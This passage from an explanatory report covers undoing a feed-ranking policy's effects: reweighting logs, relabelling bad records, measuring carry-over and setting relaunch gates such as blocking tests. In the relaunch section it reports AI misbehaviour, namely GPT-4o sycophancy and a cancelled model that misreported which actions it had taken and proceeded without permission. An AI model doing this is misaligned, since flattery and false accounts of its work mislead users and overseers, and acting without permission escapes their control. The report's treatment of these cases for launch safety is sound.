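| Saved memories and follow lists | Users' own edits, or a reset they agree to | Days to months |
| Tastes and habits | Time, or different exposure | Weeks to years |
| Creators' output | New incentives | Probably months |

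Reweighting the logs can correct the mixture of what people saw. In the last round before the toy rollback, steep ranking showed A 78.5 percent of the time, and flat ranking would have shown it 56.4 percent of the time. Each record of an A therefore gets a weight of 0.564/0.785 ≈ 0.72, and each record of a B gets 0.436/0.215 ≈ 2.03. Reweighting doesn't correct the responses, though. Users finished A videos more often because they had already come to like A more, and a model trained on the reweighted log still learns that shifted taste.

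Dropping all records from the period is simpler and removes that problem from the training data, but it also removes the evidence of what went wrong. Composer learned to emit broken tool calls because its pipeline had discarded its failures. Where people can identify the bad outputs, the operator can keep them as negative examples. For example, a flattering answer that got a thumbs-up could stay in the data with a corrected label. If the policy uncovered real preferences, as Luo and colleagues think the bedtime campaign did, the operator may have reason to keep the records unchanged.

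Reversing the shift in users' tastes needs the most justification, because it means steering them a second time. The case is strongest if the operator can show that the policy created the taste, that the taste does harm, and that the correction will stop once users' tastes match the holdout group's. Otherwise, showing an even feed or asking users what they want to see is easier to defend than deliberately tilting the feed towards B. Restoring shared counters doesn't raise this problem, because changing a popularity count doesn't change anyone's preferences.

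In the post-period, after the rollback, the operator compares users who had the new policy with the holdout. Both groups now get the old policy, so the remaining difference estimates the carry-over. If the gap in the toy example lies in users' own tastes, people who spent ten rounds with steep ranking will see 56.4 percent A after the rollback, and the holdout will see 50.4 percent. This comparison won't show a gap in shared state, which affects both groups. To detect that, the operator needs a separate market that never had the new policy, or records from before the launch.

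### Conditions for a relaunch

Waiting is a weak condition by itself. In the toy feed, a year of recovery disappears in five weeks if the gain is still 1.3. The repair has to lower the gain, and the team should test it on the audience as it is now. A simulation that starts from the old gap of 0.05 would predict that steep ranking opens with 52.5 percent A, but the actual figure could be as high as 78.5 percent.

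The team should also be able to reproduce the fault with a test that the withdrawn version fails and the repaired one passes. Failing this test should block a launch. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned to try some updates with volunteers early on, and promised to publish known limitations with each update.

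OpenAI has since cancelled a release on such grounds. In September 2026 it dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) describes the faults as fairly mundane. The model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking for permission. In 2025 OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress, and seldom to stop a launch.

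Finally, the relaunch test needs newly drawn groups of users. Companies often reuse the same groups for successive experiments, and Kohavi et al. found that this could make a harmless change appear to have a large effect, because one group was still reacting to the previous test. Redrawing the groups at random spreads this carry-over evenly between them but doesn't remove it. The team can then compare the new groups over the last few days before the relaunch, when both had the same policy. If their key measures already differ with a p-value below 0.2, Kohavi et al. recommend drawing the groups again.
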